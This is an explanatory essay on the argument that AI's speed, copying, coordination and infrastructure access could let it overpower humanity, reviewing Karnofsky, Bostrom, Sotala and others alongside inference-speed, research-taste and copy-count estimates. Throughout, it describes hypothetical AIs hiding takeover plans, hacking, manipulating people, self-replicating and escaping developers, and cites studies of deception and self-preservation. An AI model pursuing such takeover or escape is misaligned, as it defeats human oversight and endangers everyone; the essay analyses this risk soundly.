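# Speed, copying, coordination and control of infrastructure: AI's advantages over humans and the argument for catastrophic risk

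## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Artificial intelligence runs on computers, which have properties that brains lack. A program runs faster on a faster machine, and it can be copied to other machines. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that properties like these would give an advanced AI large advantages over people even if it were no cleverer than they are, and that people might then be unable to contain it or undo what it did. The worry that machines could escape human control is much older. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced it, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence with more than 100 expert contributors. The newer work adds a list of specific advantages and a claim about their consequences.

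In its barest form the argument runs:

1. Digital minds have advantages over people in speed, copying, coordination and control of machines.
2. AI systems could turn those advantages into power: money, computers, weapons, human allies, a hold over the things people depend on.
3. Enough power would defeat people's attempts to contain the systems or to reverse what they had done.
4. So if such systems acted against people, the result could be catastrophic.

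Step 4 is a conditional, and nothing in steps 1 to 3 gives an AI any reason to act against anyone. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, acknowledges this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He asks readers to suppose that people have, for some odd reason, built AIs that try to overthrow humanity, and he argues only that the attempt could succeed. He uses "defeat" literally, to mean that everyone is "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". He discusses capacity before motive because he thinks that very few things could end civilization even if they tried, and that anyone about to build one that could should have to explain why it would be safe.

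However, he stipulates coordination as well as motive, asking readers to imagine AIs that already "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity". Step 1 is supposed to establish coordination as one of AI's advantages, but here he assumes it. Readers who doubt that large numbers of AIs would work together against people won't find an answer in the essay.

A forecast of catastrophe from AI needs both capacity and motive. The philosopher John Danaher combined the two in a 2013 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). In his reconstruction of the argument, doom is likely if an entity is vastly more powerful than people and has goals that undermine theirs, and a greater-than-human AI would probably meet both conditions. An AI with hostile goals but only human abilities would be no worse than the hostile humans the world already copes with. *Misalignment or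 misuse?* (2025) assumes that an artificial general intelligence could dominate humanity and argues that it would have a reason to do so under a wide range of final goals, because domination would stop people from interfering. Karnofsky instead assumes the motive and argues for the capacity.

The evidence on motive is unsettled. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades 19 experimental studies of properties such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues judged that the studies together make loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, and no study scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real use.

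### Models, copies and agents

An AI *model* is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, mostly according to its *weights*, a very long list of numbers. Developers set these numbers through *training*, in which they run the model on enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the outputs. *Inference* means running the finished model. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run as many sessions of the model at once as the hardware allows. Each session is an *instance*, or copy. An instance becomes an *agent* when it can use software tools to pursue a task with little human oversight, for example by creating files, using websites or handing work to other instances.

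In this argument, "the AI" may mean the weights, a single instance, or millions of instances running from the same weights. Stopping an instance doesn't delete the weights, and deleting one copy of the weights doesn't affect any other copies. This is part of why containing an AI differs from locking up a person.

Training a model also costs far more than running one copy of it. Karnofsky compares this to Windows, which was expensive for Microsoft to develop but costs a user very little to run. An organisation that has just trained a model therefore already owns or rents enough hardware to run a great many copies.

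*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks. Bengio and colleagues require it to match or surpass humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks, while Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report from June, require only the level of the median person on most of them. They add that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks, because present models already are. "Human-level" is therefore a minimum set by the system's weaker abilities, and an argument that assumes AIs with only human ability probably assumes less capability than the first AGI would have.

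A *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than people, including large groups of experts, across nearly all tasks. Genewein and colleagues describe one that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology, and would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time.

### Two inventories of advantages

The earlier of the two main surveys comes from Kaj Sotala, then at the University of Helsinki and an associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, used "digital mind" for either an AGI or an upload, meaning a human mind that someone has moved into software. He sorted its possible advantages into four categories:

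- **Hardware.** A digital mind can move to a better computer. More serial speed would let it think faster, and more parallel power and memory would let it pursue more trains of thought at once.
- **Self-improvement.** It could rewrite its own algorithms, design new mental modules for particular kinds of problem, and edit out boredom or fatigue.
- **Cooperation.** It could copy itself, work with its copies without self-interest getting in the way, communicate with fewer misunderstandings, and pass on a skill once any one copy had learned it.
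- **Human handicaps.** People reason with shortcuts that misfire, tend to imagine other minds as human, and hold some beliefs because those beliefs are socially useful.

Sotala connects these advantages to danger by borrowing the idea of *optimization power*, an agent's general ability to achieve its goals. Intelligence, allies and resources all contribute to it. The risk he identifies is that a population of digital minds could have, as a group, more optimization power than humanity and very different goals. This outlines the step from advantages to power, but Sotala does not argue for it fully. Danaher, reviewing the paper, thought the advantages made a reasonably powerful case but were "not quite enough in themselves". Someone still has to show that they are the kind that lead to doom, since an AI might beat people at many things without being able to overpower them.

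According to Sotala, the hardware advantages depend on hardware continuing to improve, copying depends on having enough computers to run the copies, and nearly everything else depends on minds being easy to understand and modify. Fourteen years later, that last condition seems only partly met. Developers can copy weights exactly and train a model further, but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, they cannot fully predict or control the behaviour that training will produce. The category of human handicaps has held up less well than the others, because today's models learn largely from human writing and may pick up human errors from it.

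Sotala also considers the objection that the world already contains agents more powerful than any individual, such as corporations, governments and churches, and that AGI would merely make these organisations stronger. He replies that an organisation can add staff but cannot make any of them think faster, and that as it grows it becomes less efficient and easier for internal interest groups to capture. The argument about speed is strong. The arguments about efficiency and capture depend on whether a large population of AIs would avoid these problems, and Sotala argues only that AIs *might* be built to do so.

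He also does not think the danger requires a sudden leap. Digital minds could stay fairly weak for years, or several coalitions of them could keep one another in check, until a breakthrough in hardware or software upset the balance.

Genewein and colleagues give a list that is closer to the systems that exist now. They start by observing that an AI is completely described by code, which any sufficiently powerful digital computer can run faster or slower, or pause for as long as its operators like. They derive six advantages from this, all of which grow with more computing power.

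| Advantage | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in and producing information at high bandwidth; present language models can ingest several books in seconds |
| Internal processing speed | Extra computing power either speeds up one line of thought or adds parallel ones, perhaps with diminishing returns |
| Working memory and memorization | A working memory far larger than a person's, and recall of large parts of the internet |
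| Substrate independence | Moving from one computer to another, possibly while running, or spreading across several |
| Lossless replication | Copying the memory state as well as the code, so that operators can back up, start, halt and resume instances at will |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Storing one instance's experience and replaying it to train others; instances of the same model can even share the raw learning signal |

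Input and output speed, processing speed and memory belong under "speed" in step 1. Substrate independence and replication belong under "copying", and shared experience is part of "coordination". Neither the table nor Sotala's categories include control of machines. The omission seems right, because running as software does not by itself give a program control of a power grid. Such control depends on what people connect AI systems to, or on what the systems can break into.

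Bengio and colleagues treat control of infrastructure as a separate condition. They say loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the AI the opportunity to do so. They describe the environment by how critical the connected systems are, what channels the AI has for affecting the world, and what actions it has permission to take. Genewein and colleagues exclude physical interfaces and legal constraints from their scope. Step 1 therefore combines three advantages that come with being software with a fourth, control of infrastructure, which people have to grant or the AI has to seize.

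Genewein and colleagues concede that digital systems also have disadvantages. Analog computation could in principle use less energy, and a digital system has to convert signals between analog and digital form whenever it deals with the physical world. They also cite N. Lawrence, who argues that people communicate so slowly, relative to how much they process internally, that they have had to form rich models of the world and of one another. A machine with a very fast connection may not need such models and so may never form them. Training on human data seems to make up for at least some of this lack, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether it is enough.

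They are blunt that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they group its limits under six headings:

- **Physics:** the speed of light, for instance, and the minimum energy that computation requires.
- **Real time:** experiments on organisms, economies or the weather run at their own pace unless a computer can simulate them precisely enough.
- **Physical manipulation:** building things takes time, energy and materials.
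- **Ignorance:** incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement restrict what anyone can predict or control.
- **Complexity:** some problems demand more computation than is practical, although approximate solutions often do well.
- **Logic:** no program can answer certain questions at all.

Of these limits, real time and physical manipulation matter most for the step from advantages to power. Thinking a thousand times faster than an engineer does not by itself let an AI build a factory a thousand times sooner. But none of these limits establishes how much power an AI would need to overcome people, and Genewein and colleagues warn that it is hard to predict from the list whether any particular feat is possible.

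### Winning by intelligence or by numbers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively far more intelligent, much as people are compared with other animals. The Effective Altruism Forum gives these two definitions in its reference entries *Speed superintelligence* and *Quality superintelligence*. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general domains. Bostrom expects that any of the three could eventually build the others.

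Such a system might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for technological and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination. How large they must be depends on the opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, another of the forum's entries, observes that a technology good enough to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may be much harder than destruction. Step 4 does not require domination, since an AI that destroyed civilization and itself in the same attack would still have caused a catastrophe.

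In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, participants disagreed about a historical example. One cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Others objected that disease accounted for much of the Spanish success and that many local rebels joined the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could also find local allies, and might work behind the scenes in a war between human factions.

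In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a very fast and unexpected jump in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, but said that short of that "I don't see much reason to think of AI as exceptional". He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries after a thousandfold rise in productivity. Developers have since announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a leading project would now need a smaller increase in productivity to match the militaries, though Christiano's point about surprise does not depend on the size of the budget.

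In Bostrom's version of the argument, which Karnofsky calls the "standard" one, an AI wins by being much more intelligent than its opponents. In Karnofsky's summary, the AI would improve its own design, hack software across the world, manipulate people, generate vast wealth and invent weapons that could overpower armies. It would also plan well enough never to attempt a takeover that people could detect and stop.

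Karnofsky finds this persuasive but thinks the danger does not rest on it. Even if each AI could do no more than a skilled person working remotely from a computer, he estimates that its creators could run several hundred million copies. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, until AIs rivalled humanity in population and resources. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization using only the internet.

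The two versions depend on different steps. Bostrom needs superintelligence for step 1, and it must be well ahead of any rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He needs to assume little about coordination if the winner is a single system. His step 2 assumes that superior intelligence yields superior technology, and that technology yields dominance. Critics challenge this step, where Bostrom attributes humanity's dominant position to a slightly expanded set of mental faculties compared with other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised that claim, according to the reading group's next instalment, *Superintelligence 8*. If step 2 holds, step 3 needs little further defence, since an agent able to dominate the whole world can by definition defeat attempts to contain it.

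Karnofsky's step 1 requires copying and coordination; speed helps but isn't essential. No single AI has to be ahead of the rest, because he compares the total number and resources of AIs, whichever companies run them, with those of humans. His step 2 relies mostly on ordinary economic activity, such as earning wages, trading for profit and doing research. It also depends on the large assumption that people will spread AIs through the economy and perhaps put them in charge of robots and weapons. Step 3 is harder for him than for Bostrom, because his AIs begin without a technological lead to protect them and run on servers that people can switch off. He grants that this would make things harder for them and devotes an appendix to ways they might get around it. The two versions could also differ on whether people could later undo such a takeover.

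Doubts that superintelligence is possible or near therefore challenge Bostrom's argument but hardly affect Karnofsky's. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has separate headings for "Superintelligence Is Required" and "AI Has No Body" in the same chapter. Other recent statements of the argument combine the versions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts AIs that can outsmart people and whose combined cognitive capabilities far exceed humanity's, and warns that they could take over if their goals are not aligned with human interests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a hypothetical system far cleverer than people persuading them to leave it plugged in. It also describes such a system spreading copies of itself through the internet, which computer viruses do without any intelligence.

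The versions also overlap at the top end. Genewein and colleagues allow that one superintelligence might consist of millions of instances acting in parallel, and they count combining many AGIs into a group as one route to superintelligence. A well-organised population of the size Karnofsky describes might meet both their definition of superintelligence and Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence, even if no single copy were cleverer than a capable person.

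## How much faster than people could an AI think and act?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known comparison of speeds. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times the rate. An AI would not necessarily think ten million times as fast as a person, because neither a neuron's firing nor a processor's cycle is a thought, and the brain makes up for slow neurons by using billions of them at once.

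A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight it uses. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, has eight billion weights, so it needs about 16 billion operations per token. A processor that ran at two billion cycles per second and did one operation per cycle would take about eight seconds per token, which is much slower than talking. AI chips avoid this by doing many operations at the same time, and their clock rate often isn't what limits their speed. Er (2026) explains in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, a post for the chipmaker Cerebras, that ordinary AI chips lose the most time moving a large model's weights in and out of memory for every new token.

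Output rates are a better basis for comparison. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a model that produces 100 tokens a second writes about 75 words a second. People speak at about 150 words a minute, or 2.5 a second, so the model produces words about 30 times faster.

The fastest systems of 2026 are much faster than that. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a top speed of 750 tokens a second for its GPT-5.6 Sol model on Cerebras chips, up to 14 times the standard rate. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens a second for the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.6, also on Cerebras chips, which was 23 times the median cloud provider's speed. The startup Taalas claims 17,000 tokens a second for each user from a chip with Llama 3.1 8B permanently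 wired into it, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*.

| System | Tokens per second | Words per second | Multiple of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, median cloud provider | about 43 | 32 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 40 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 563 | 225 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 736 | 294 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on the Taalas chip | 17,000 | 12,750 | 5,100 |

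The last row is a poor guide to what a dangerous AI could do. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, notes that the model dates from July 2024 and that Taalas has compressed it aggressively. But the row does show that present frontier models run at speeds far below any physical limit. Providers are also starting to serve frontier models faster. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports up to eight times the standard speed for OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra, this time on Nvidia's chips.

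Speech is only a rough proxy for thought, because people work out a good deal without putting it into words, and a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning about something an expert sees at a glance. The time taken to finish a whole task is more informative. Er reports that when Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol on GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional knowledge work, the Ultrafast version finished 5.6 times faster than the standard one. The Ultrafast version can generate tokens up to 14 times faster, but some of the time presumably went on steps that faster generation doesn't shorten, such as running programs and waiting for tools.

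### Serial speed and parallel work

*Serial speed* is how fast one line of thought runs. Adding computers does not necessarily increase it, because many problems have steps that need the answer to an earlier step. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives the limit. Suppose *n* processors can share a fraction *f* of a job while the rest has to happen in order. The job then runs faster by a factor of

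1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

The first term in the denominator is the time for the part of the job that cannot be split among processors, and the second is the time for the rest, which the processors share. With 1,000 processors and a job that is 95% parallel, the denominator is 0.05 + 0.00095, and the speedup is about 20. A million processors would give almost the same speedup, because the 5% that cannot be split still takes as long as before.

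The formula also applies to faster thinking. Suppose a project is four-fifths thought and one-fifth physical waiting, and an AI doing it thinks 50 times faster than people would. The denominator is 0.2 + 0.8/50, or 0.216, so the project finishes about 4.6 times as fast. If the AI thought 225 times faster, that figure would rise only to 4.9. Past a certain point, faster thinking speeds up the project very little unless something also shortens the waiting.

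Sotala describes Amdahl's law and a reply to it by the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed in 1988 that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems rather than finish the old ones sooner. The part of the work that has to be done in order stays about the same size while the parallel part grows. An AI with a thousand times the hardware might therefore reach a decision only 20 times faster, or it might take just as long but weigh far more possibilities, which is an advantage but not one of speed.

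Operators have to trade the number of copies of a model they run against the speed of each copy. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras faster tokens please* describes the basic trade-off of inference as one between tokens per second for each chip and tokens per second for each user. A chip that serves many sessions at once produces more text in total, but each session gets it more slowly. Estimates of how many copies could run on the world's hardware and of how fast one copy could run therefore rely on the same chips, so multiplying the two maximums would overstate the total output.

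Even a mind that runs just 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month of extra thinking time each year, and Sotala argues that this would be enough to outcompete any mind with equal skills and resources. The gain is that large only if the mind spends the whole year thinking. If a fifth of the work is waiting, as in the example above, the gain falls to about four weeks. Four weeks a year might decide a race to patent something, but in most businesses it would hardly affect a competitor with better customers.

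### The speed explosion

So far this section has treated the AI's speed as fixed, but in an older argument it rises without limit. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and quotes a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published in 1996. Suppose each doubling of computing speed takes engineers two years of work, and AIs as capable as those engineers take over the job. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one calendar year, and the doubling after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so speed would pass every finite limit within four years.

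Chalmers distinguishes this *speed explosion* from the better-known intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a cleverer one. Either could in principle happen without the other, though they would reinforce each other. He accepts that physics rules out infinite speed and argues only that machines might keep getting faster until they neared the physical limits, which are probably far above the brain's speed. He also notes that Yudkowsky later marked the 1996 article obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends.

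This argument's weakness is that it counts the time needed to design chips but not the time needed to make them. Suppose each generation needs two years of design work, as before, plus a fixed six months of manufacturing. Ten doublings would then take about nine years instead of just under four, and every later doubling would take roughly six months however fast the designers thought. A thousandfold increase in nine years is still very fast by historical standards, but it is ordinary exponential growth, limited by manufacturing time. Sotala lists the time needed to build computers among the things that could halt a speed explosion, and Genewein and colleagues also expect chip manufacturing to dampen any cycle of AIs improving AIs.

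A second problem, which Sotala mentions in passing, is that advances in computing power had become mostly parallel by 2012, so new hardware did not automatically run one line of thought faster. The jump to 750 or 981 tokens a second came from redesigning the chip around the bottleneck. Er explains that Cerebras puts 44 gigabytes of memory on each of its dinner-plate-sized chips, so the weights never have to leave the chip.

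An AI that writes more efficient code for existing chips speeds up itself and its successors as soon as someone installs the code, without waiting for a factory to make new chips. Harris quotes OpenAI's inference lead, Philippe Tillet, as saying that GPT-6 Astra can write high-performance code for Nvidia's chips. This is a real but modest example of the loop Solomonoff had in mind. It doesn't show that the loop accelerates, since a given chip can do only a limited number of operations a second and each improvement leaves less waste to remove.

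### Do experiments set the pace?

Chip-making is one example of how real time and physical work limit any intelligence. Genewein and colleagues grant that even purely digital researchers would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. Regulators, courts and customers also add delays because they make decisions at human speed.

Institutions are probably the least reliable of these brakes on an AI acting against people. A drug company waits for a regulator because it wants permission to sell the drug, but such an AI would not need that permission. If it meant to get rich by trading with people, as Karnofsky's AIs do, it would still have to wait for customers and suppliers to sign contracts at their usual pace.

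The standard reply to the experimental bottleneck is that a better researcher needs fewer experiments. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress quoted in *TastyBench*, warned that automated research would hit "sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks" unless AIs also became better at choosing experiments. Better choices would let them learn more from each hour spent waiting for results. Until recently, nobody had measured skill at choosing experiments separately from skill at coding them.

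In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested AIs on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing data to train a language model. The AI under test acts as a Researcher that describes an experiment, reads the result and describes the next one. A second AI, the Coder (always Claude Opus 4.8), writes all the experimental code and runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same Coder under the same limits and had no AI help in designing experiments. They used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

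They scored each AI by its *compute multiplier*. If the best expert needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a certain result and the AI needed 10, the multiplier is 2. Because each run does one experiment at a time, a multiplier of 2 halves the wait for results on the same hardware, and the bottleneck argument is about that wait.

Of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly from task to task. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Among frontier models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since then. The quality of the final results, regardless of the time taken, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Since December 2025, then, the speed at which AIs reach an expert's result has improved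 much faster than the quality of their final results.

If all the waiting in the earlier example were for experiments of this kind, a multiplier of 2.3 would cut it from one-fifth of the project's original time to less than a tenth, and the overall speedup would rise from 4.6 to about 9.7. Better judgment would then help more than any further increase in thinking speed. But that is a strong assumption, because these experiments ran on one chip and typically took under ten minutes to score, while frontier research works at far larger scale with less clear measures of success. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the scoring method and the validation data. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop was not statistically significant with only four tasks, and the experts it was compared with had been given the scoring method.

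Two of their side experiments bear on whether more reasoning can replace waiting for experimental results. In the first, they made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while each experiment ran, until the model had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It became 1.38 times as efficient with chip time, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no real effect. In the second, they asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess and the best accuracy that random noise allows. A researcher who could predict results reliably would not have to run most of the experiments.

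The evidence here partly supports the common criticism that AI models only recombine what people have already found. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI label 540 of the models' submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so the tasks may leave little room for invention. A more serious gap is that TasteVal gives every researcher the problem, so it doesn't test the separate skill of choosing which problem to work on. That skill is hard to score. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark is an attempt to do so with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, but the company estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time.

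Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model. This raised the probability of a "taste-only singularity", in which better research judgment alone keeps speeding up AI progress, from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It is a version of Solomonoff's argument that doesn't rely on making new chips, and it depends on whether a three-month doubling time from eight small tasks holds for research at frontier scale.

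### Reaction time in a conflict

The bottlenecks slow scientific research the most. A conflict over computers has fewer of them, because copying a file or changing a password doesn't require a factory or an experiment. The people on the other side also have to notice that something is wrong, contact one another and agree on what to do. If that takes an hour, a single AI instance running at 750 tokens a second can write about two million words before they act. Most of those words would be reasoning or code, and many of the AI's actions would have to wait for other machines to respond, though usually only for seconds.

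Software could spread faster than people could respond long before AI could plan anything. The Slammer worm of January 2003 was a 376-byte program that spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. The computer scientist David Moore and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak and found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. That was too fast for people to coordinate a response. However, Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, and machines with the fix installed were safe from the worm. In cases like this, preparation works better than reaction, provided that the defenders know of the weakness first.

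The SolarWinds attack of 2020, by contrast, went unnoticed for about nine months. The attackers hid a back door in updates to a network-management program, and customers began installing the updates in March. The security firm FireEye exposed the operation on 13 December. That same day, the US government's cybersecurity agency ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the program by noon the next day. Attackers who can stay hidden that long don't need to think faster than anyone. Speed matters most after discovery, and a fast AI could do a lot in a day. At 750 tokens a second, one instance would write about 49 million words in that time.

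Defenders can use fast AI too. When a system fails, OpenAI's own engineers use Ultrafast mode to read logs, test explanations and help prepare a fix, though OpenAI says "engineers remain responsible for judgment and deployment". Keeping human approval is sensible, but by Amdahl's law it takes up a larger share of the response time as the other steps get faster. Suppose a response used to take an hour, with 50 minutes for analysis and ten for human approval. Making the analysis 14 times faster cuts the total to about 14 minutes, nearly three-quarters of which is approval. An AI attacker has no approval step, and defenders could remove theirs by letting software cut connections without asking. But false alarms would then shut down working systems, and an attacker might cause some of those alarms on purpose.

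Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, suggests that an AI opponent might change while people deliberate. He imagines AIs editing their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so that several generations pass within minutes. This is already realistic for the programs and instructions that surround a model, but retraining a frontier model's weights takes large numbers of chips and, at present, days or more. An AI that had escaped its developers could rewrite its tools and plans faster than people could study them, but for some time it would probably be running on much the same weights, which its developers would still have and could test.

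## How many copies could run at once, and how much could they do?

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy, mostly because training involves trillions of tokens. By a common rule of thumb, each token also takes about six arithmetic operations per weight during training, compared with two when the finished model runs. The computation used to train a model could therefore run it on three times as much text as it was trained on. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so the same computation would let the finished model process about 45 trillion.

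Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated in its October 2025 post *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* that a person thinks about 240,000 tokens' worth of words in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 45 trillion tokens would take one person 750,000 years of full-time work. A small model's tokens are not as useful as a person's thoughts, but the same rule applies to larger models. It is less exact for the newest ones, because developers also train them by having them attempt tasks many times, so part of their training consists of running the model.

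### Karnofsky's division

The "several hundred million copies" in Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay come from a single division. He counts computation in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and supposes that the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 32 million seconds, so 10¹⁶ seconds is roughly 300 million years. That is enough for a developer to run 300 million copies for a year, or 1.2 billion for three months.

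Both inputs come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computation that human-level AI would need partly by comparison with the brain. Karnofsky wanted figures that fit an early arrival, around 2036. He assumes that running the AI takes about a tenth of the computation in Cotra's central estimate, and that training it takes about ten times her central estimate of what would be available in 2036. He says her central assumptions would give an even larger population, but at a later date.

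Three hundred million is about 6% of the world's working-age population. That share understates the labour involved, because the copies could run day and night. Each would work 168 hours a week instead of the standard 40, so together they would put in as many hours as about 1.3 billion full-time employees.

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Karnofsky's training figure of 10³⁰ FLOP is about 2,000 times that. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, training runs would reach Karnofsky's figure around 2030.

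Developers might also reach human-level AI with much less training compute than Karnofsky assumed, which in his calculation would make the first population of copies smaller. With Grok 4's training compute and his figure for the compute each copy needs, the calculation gives about 160,000 copies running for a year, comparable to the workforce of a large company and too few to rival humanity.

However, a leading developer owns much more hardware than one training run needs. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and used about 44% of them to run models. Those chips did around 10²⁵ FLOP a day, so in 50 days they did as much computation as it took to train Grok 4. The initial number of copies depends more on a company's total stock of chips than on the amount of computation in its last training run.

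Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run a human-level AI is harder to check, since no one knows how much such an AI will need. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model when Epoch AI did its calculation, probably used between 100 billion and 600 billion FLOP per token. At the speed of human thought, about eight tokens a second, it would need at most 5 × 10¹² FLOP per second, a twentieth of Karnofsky's figure. But current models use more tokens on a job than a person would, because they reason at length, reread files and try again after mistakes. On software tasks that the nonprofit evaluator METR had timed, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on work that takes a person an hour. To finish that work in an hour, it would need between 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

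Chips also lose time waiting for data from memory, so Epoch AI assumed that only 5% to 30% of their capacity does useful work. A developer would therefore need hardware rated at between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each human-equivalent worker. Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ is towards the low end of this range. His estimate of the computing power needed has therefore held up reasonably well for the kind of work that models can already do, though a system that could do everything a person can might need more.

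### Estimates from real hardware

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about seven million "digital workers" in October 2025. It first compared the company's chips with its message traffic to estimate that OpenAI's models produced 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that total by 240,000 tokens of human thought per worker per day gives 80 million workers. Dividing it instead by the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for a day's worth of METR's tasks gives between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two approaches to get seven million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

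The interval is wide enough to support very different conclusions, but even its low end is about 40 times the combined staff of the frontier AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000. The estimate also covers only tasks that models can do. Seven million digital workers could not have replaced that many employees, because most jobs include some tasks at which GPT-5 failed no matter how many tokens it used.

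Forecasters had expected numbers of about this size. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on how to make such estimates, quotes the researcher Tom Davidson as predicting three million parallel copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AGI arrived, and expected them to run at more than ten times human speed soon afterwards.

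A more recent estimate, in Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), covers the whole world. It uses the projected supply of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production of AI chips, to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip could run at once. With today's most capable models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, working as many hours as eight billion full-time employees. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes this as the upper bound.

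| Estimate | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | The computation for one training run of 10³⁰ FLOP | About 300 million copies for a year |
| Epoch AI | The chips OpenAI used to run models in 2025 | 7 million workers (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Li and Bye, top models | AI chips made worldwide, 2025–2027 | Hours of 140–700 million full-time employees |
| Li and Bye, cheap model | The same chips | Hours of 8 billion full-time employees |

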